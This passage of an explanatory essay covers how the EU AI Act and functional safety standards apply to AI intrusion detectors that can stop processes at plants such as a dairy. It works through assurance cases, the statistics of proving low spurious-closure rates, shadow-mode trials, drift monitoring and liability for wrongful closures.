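The argument for including the detector rests on the harm its errors can cause. The amended definition also covers any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, notes that this can capture systems that seem unrelated to safety. A false alarm that stops a town's water pumps could lower the pressure enough to contaminate the supply. Courts use recitals to interpret an EU law, but a recital can't override the law's articles, where this definition appears.

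The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page give this side some support. The grid monitor that counts as pure cybersecurity only alerts staff and operates independently of the systems that control the grid. The Commission also excludes a tool that warns of coming outages, partly because a false warning doesn't cause one. Neither reason applies to a detector that stops pumps. Selling the detector and the stopping function as separate products might not help the supplier, because the draft treats AI systems that work together for a high-risk purpose as one system.

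Regulators who follow the draft guidelines would probably exclude the pump-stopping detector if its supplier sold it purely as a security product. That would be a poor result, because a mistaken stop does the same harm however the product is sold. The Commission could fix this in the final version by limiting the cybersecurity exception to products that cannot stop or change a physical process.

The draft is also unclear about human involvement. Under it, requiring a person's approval is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk class. Yet one example treats anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid shutdowns as high-risk, while another excludes anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks, so a supplier of process detectors could cite either one.

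### Postponed until December 2027

These questions have no immediate legal effect. The European Union postponed the duties for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules now start on 2 August 2028. The reasons for the delay included late technical standards and slow appointment of national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development.

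The classification guidelines are late too. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission has promised the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines won't be legally binding, but regulators will use them as a starting point.

A supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a detector model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. It isn't clear whether retraining a detector on new attacks counts as a significant change. If it does, a supplier could avoid the duties by not retraining its detector, which would make its customers less safe.

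Even if the Act classified a water utility's detector as high-risk, the supplier would normally assess its own product. Of the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometrics can currently require an outside assessment.

### Keeping safety systems separate

When deciding whether an AI system is a safety component, the European Commission also considers whether a backup would prevent the harm. For the dairy's boiler, that backup is the safety instrumented system that shuts off the burner. Detailed standards for such systems include IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which adapts it to process plants such as refineries and chemical works.

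Under these standards, engineers estimate how dangerous a hazard is and assign the protective function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function that the plant needs no more than once a year may fail between 1 and 10 times in every 100 demands. Each higher level divides those numbers by ten.

Catching 95% of attacks is not enough to show that a detector meets safety integrity level (SIL) 1, even though a 5% failure rate seems to fall within that level's limit. The levels also require disciplined design and testing, and the calculation mainly concerns hardware that fails at random, whereas an attacker who finds a method the detector misses can use it every time.

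Without separation, the detector and the safety system could fail together. Suppose an intruder tries to raise the boiler's pressure to a dangerous level. If the detector misses 1 attempt in 20, the safety system fails on 1 demand in 500, and the two fail independently, both fail in only 1 attempt in 10,000. But if the detector's software can change the safety system's settings, an intruder who takes over that software may defeat both.

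In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant used the Triton malware to reprogram its safety controllers from a connected engineering workstation. The controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, which alerted staff to the intrusion. A detector should therefore have no means of changing a safety system's settings, triggering it or blocking it, though it may read the system's data, preferably over a one-way connection.

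IEC 61511 also requires designers to specify how often a safety system may stop the process by mistake. The agencies' guidance has no equivalent for detectors, but an owner could write a maximum rate of spurious containment into the purchase contract.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. It describes options but doesn't set requirements. It sorts uses of AI by how much they can influence a safety function, from AI that makes the function's decisions to AI that engineers have separated well enough to have no effect on it. A ransomware detector belongs at the separated end, but it doesn't qualify if it can isolate the screen on which operators respond to a dangerous boiler pressure.

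### One claim and its evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the dairy's owner wants to support the claim that "this detector may close the office–plant link unattended", for up to an hour at a time. The case might break down like this:

| Subclaim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The dairy can run safely without the link for an hour, at any time | Test closures, including during deliveries and maintenance | Someone makes the plant depend on a new office server |
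| The software can close the link but do nothing else in the plant | Firewall settings, and attempts by hired testers to make it do more | Staff give its account extra rights |
| Spurious closures are rarer than an agreed limit | Records from shadow mode | A new model or a new product line |
| The software closes the link in time during most attacks | Staged attacks | Real attackers use other methods |
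| Somebody can reopen the link at any hour | Timed exercises at night | The trained people leave |

The first subclaim matters most for safety. If the dairy can cope with a closure at any moment, a mistaken closure costs money but doesn't endanger anyone, even if an attacker provokes it. The evidence is also fairly easy to collect. A long unannounced test could cost as much as a real mistake, about $50,000 in the earlier example, so the owner could begin with five-minute closures.

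The fourth subclaim matters less for permission to act. If it is false, the owner has wasted money and may feel safer than they should, but the closures are no more dangerous.

The third step is the weakest because spurious closures should be rare, and the owner needs a very long record to show that they are. By the time the owner has that record, the detector or the plant may have changed.

### How long a trial has to run

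Suppose spurious closures happen at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year. The chance of seeing none in *n* plant-years, where a plant-year is one plant observed for one year, is

P(no spurious closures) = e^(−*λn*).

The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

*λ* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* plant-years without a mistake, the owner can be 95% confident that the mistake rate is below about 3/*n* a year. Showing that the rate is below one per decade takes 30 plant-years without a mistake, or 47 plant-years in total if one spurious closure occurs during the trial.

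| Rate the owner wants to rule out | Plant-years needed with no spurious closures | Plant-years needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 a year | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 a year | 3 | 4.7 |
| 1 in ten years | 30 | 47 |
| 1 in 100 years | 300 | 474 |

The owner should choose the length in advance, because extending a trial until the result looks good makes the 95% unreliable.

A good detector can easily fail this test. If it closes the link by mistake once every 30 years on average, its error rate is a third of the one-per-decade limit, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30 plant-years without a mistake. Even at one mistake per century, the chance is 74%.

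The dairy may not need such a strict limit. In the earlier example, closing the link promptly during an attack saved 50 times as much as a mistaken closure cost. With one attack every ten years, a detector that stopped the attack would break even at five mistaken closures a year. Ruling out that rate takes about seven months, but the trial should last at least a year to cover the yearly maintenance. An owner who wants a margin might choose a limit of one a year, which takes three plant-years to demonstrate.

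This relaxed limit is reasonable only if the dairy has shown that it can run without the link. A pipeline that has to stop whenever the link closes would need a limit closer to the bottom of the table, and its operator could probably never collect the evidence for it. Improving the plant's ability to run without the link can therefore save more time than improving the detector.

### Shadow mode and pooled sites

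In shadow mode, the detector runs on live data and records when it would have closed the link, but it cannot close the link itself. Its mistakes do almost no harm, so the owner can start running it before knowing how good it is.

Somebody still has to investigate each would-be closure soon, while people remember what they were doing. It is safest to count any that nobody can explain as spurious, because otherwise the owner could get a clean record by investigating badly.

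Shadow mode can't show what happens after the link closes. Hundreds of computers could retry their connections, and the detector might treat that burst of traffic as further evidence of an attack and keep the link closed. The detector should therefore be running during the test closures.

It also produces little evidence about real attacks. At one attack per plant every ten years, 30 plant-years would include about three. Staged attacks can provide some of the missing evidence. If a detector catches 59 different staged attacks in a row, the owner can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of attacks of that kind. The result doesn't apply to attacks by an intruder who has studied the detector.

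No dairy will wait 30 years, so suppliers have to pool data from many sites. Thirty plants can provide 30 plant-years of data in one year. Ninety plants could do it in four months, but the data from all of them might then exclude the summer heat or the annual maintenance.

Pooling gives the average rate across the plants, which may be wrong for a particular one. Suppose 27 of the 30 plants never have a spurious closure, while the other three average one a year each because they share an unusual backup program. The group would then average one closure per plant per decade, which is exactly the limit, and would have a 5% chance of a year with none. If the dairy uses that backup program, its rate is ten times the average. A year in shadow mode at the dairy itself would help, since a year there with no spurious closures would put an upper limit of about three a year on its rate, which is below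 the break-even rate.

Plants with the same supplier can also fail at the same time, as CrowdStrike's customers did. Thirty plants running for a year provide 30 plant-years of evidence about local faults, such as a technician's odd script, but only one year of evidence about the supplier's updates. By the same formula, one year without a bad update shows only that bad updates occur fewer than about three times a year. Adding plants doesn't improve that estimate, so the owner has to rely on staged rollouts and the supplier's longer history.

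### Changes after approval

Strictly speaking, a trial provides evidence only for the version of the detector that was tested. A supplier that retrained its model every month and restarted the count each time would need 360 plants to collect 30 plant-years on each version.

A practical alternative is to store the trial data and run each new version on it. Processing thirty plant-years of recordings might take only days, and the owner could then see whether the new version would have closed the link. The supplier must not train or tune the model on those recordings, because a clean result would then be weak evidence. The recordings also gradually become outdated as the plant changes.

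Drift can make the evidence invalid even if the model doesn't change. The false positive rate of one SWaT detector rose about tenfold in two years. If the dairy's detector went from one spurious closure every 30 years to one every three years, the owner would wait three years on average for the first sign of the increase.

The owner would notice the change much sooner by logging near misses, in which the detector comes close to closing the link. Suppose there are normally two a month. If the rate rises tenfold, there will be about 20 in the next month. The owner could set the fallback that CISA recommends to trigger on the eighth near miss in a month, returning the software to raising alerts until someone finds the cause. At the usual rate, chance alone would trigger this fallback about once in 75 years.

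The owner should also repeat the assurance case's easier tests on a schedule, especially the test closures of the link. A new cloud service for printing labels, for example, could make the dairy depend on the link without the security team knowing.

### Who answers for a wrongful closure

The nine agencies say that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. They advise owners to define roles clearly in advance, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. For the dairy, this means a named manager approves the closure rule and its limits, and the operator on duty isn't to blame when the software follows that rule.

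The fault could still lie with the supplier for sending a bad model, the dairy for not mentioning planned maintenance, or an outside security firm for taking three hours to respond to a call. Determining who was at fault requires good records. CISA recommends logging the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish a closure by the software from one by an employee. The log should also include the model version, the evidence and the score.

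Contracts often leave the customer with most of the loss. After the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike's lawyers told Delta that the companies' contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the single-digit millions of dollars, far below the losses Delta reported. CISA advises owners to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to explain their products' AI features and let the owner switch them off. It also advises owners to expect suppliers to disclose signs that the AI can act inappropriately. A dairy may have too little bargaining power to get all of this, but a group of dairies buying together might.

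Product liability law would be of little help to the dairy. The EU's new rules apply to products, including software and AI, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under them, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work. An employee injured by a faulty detector might have a claim against the supplier, but the dairy couldn't use these rules to recover the cost of spoiled milk.

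Responsibility should also extend to attacks where the software failed to trigger a closure. If managers investigate only the software's mistaken actions, the staff who set its action threshold will learn to set it so high that the software never acts. A missed attack costs the dairy far more than a mistaken closure, so managers should investigate it at least as thoroughly.
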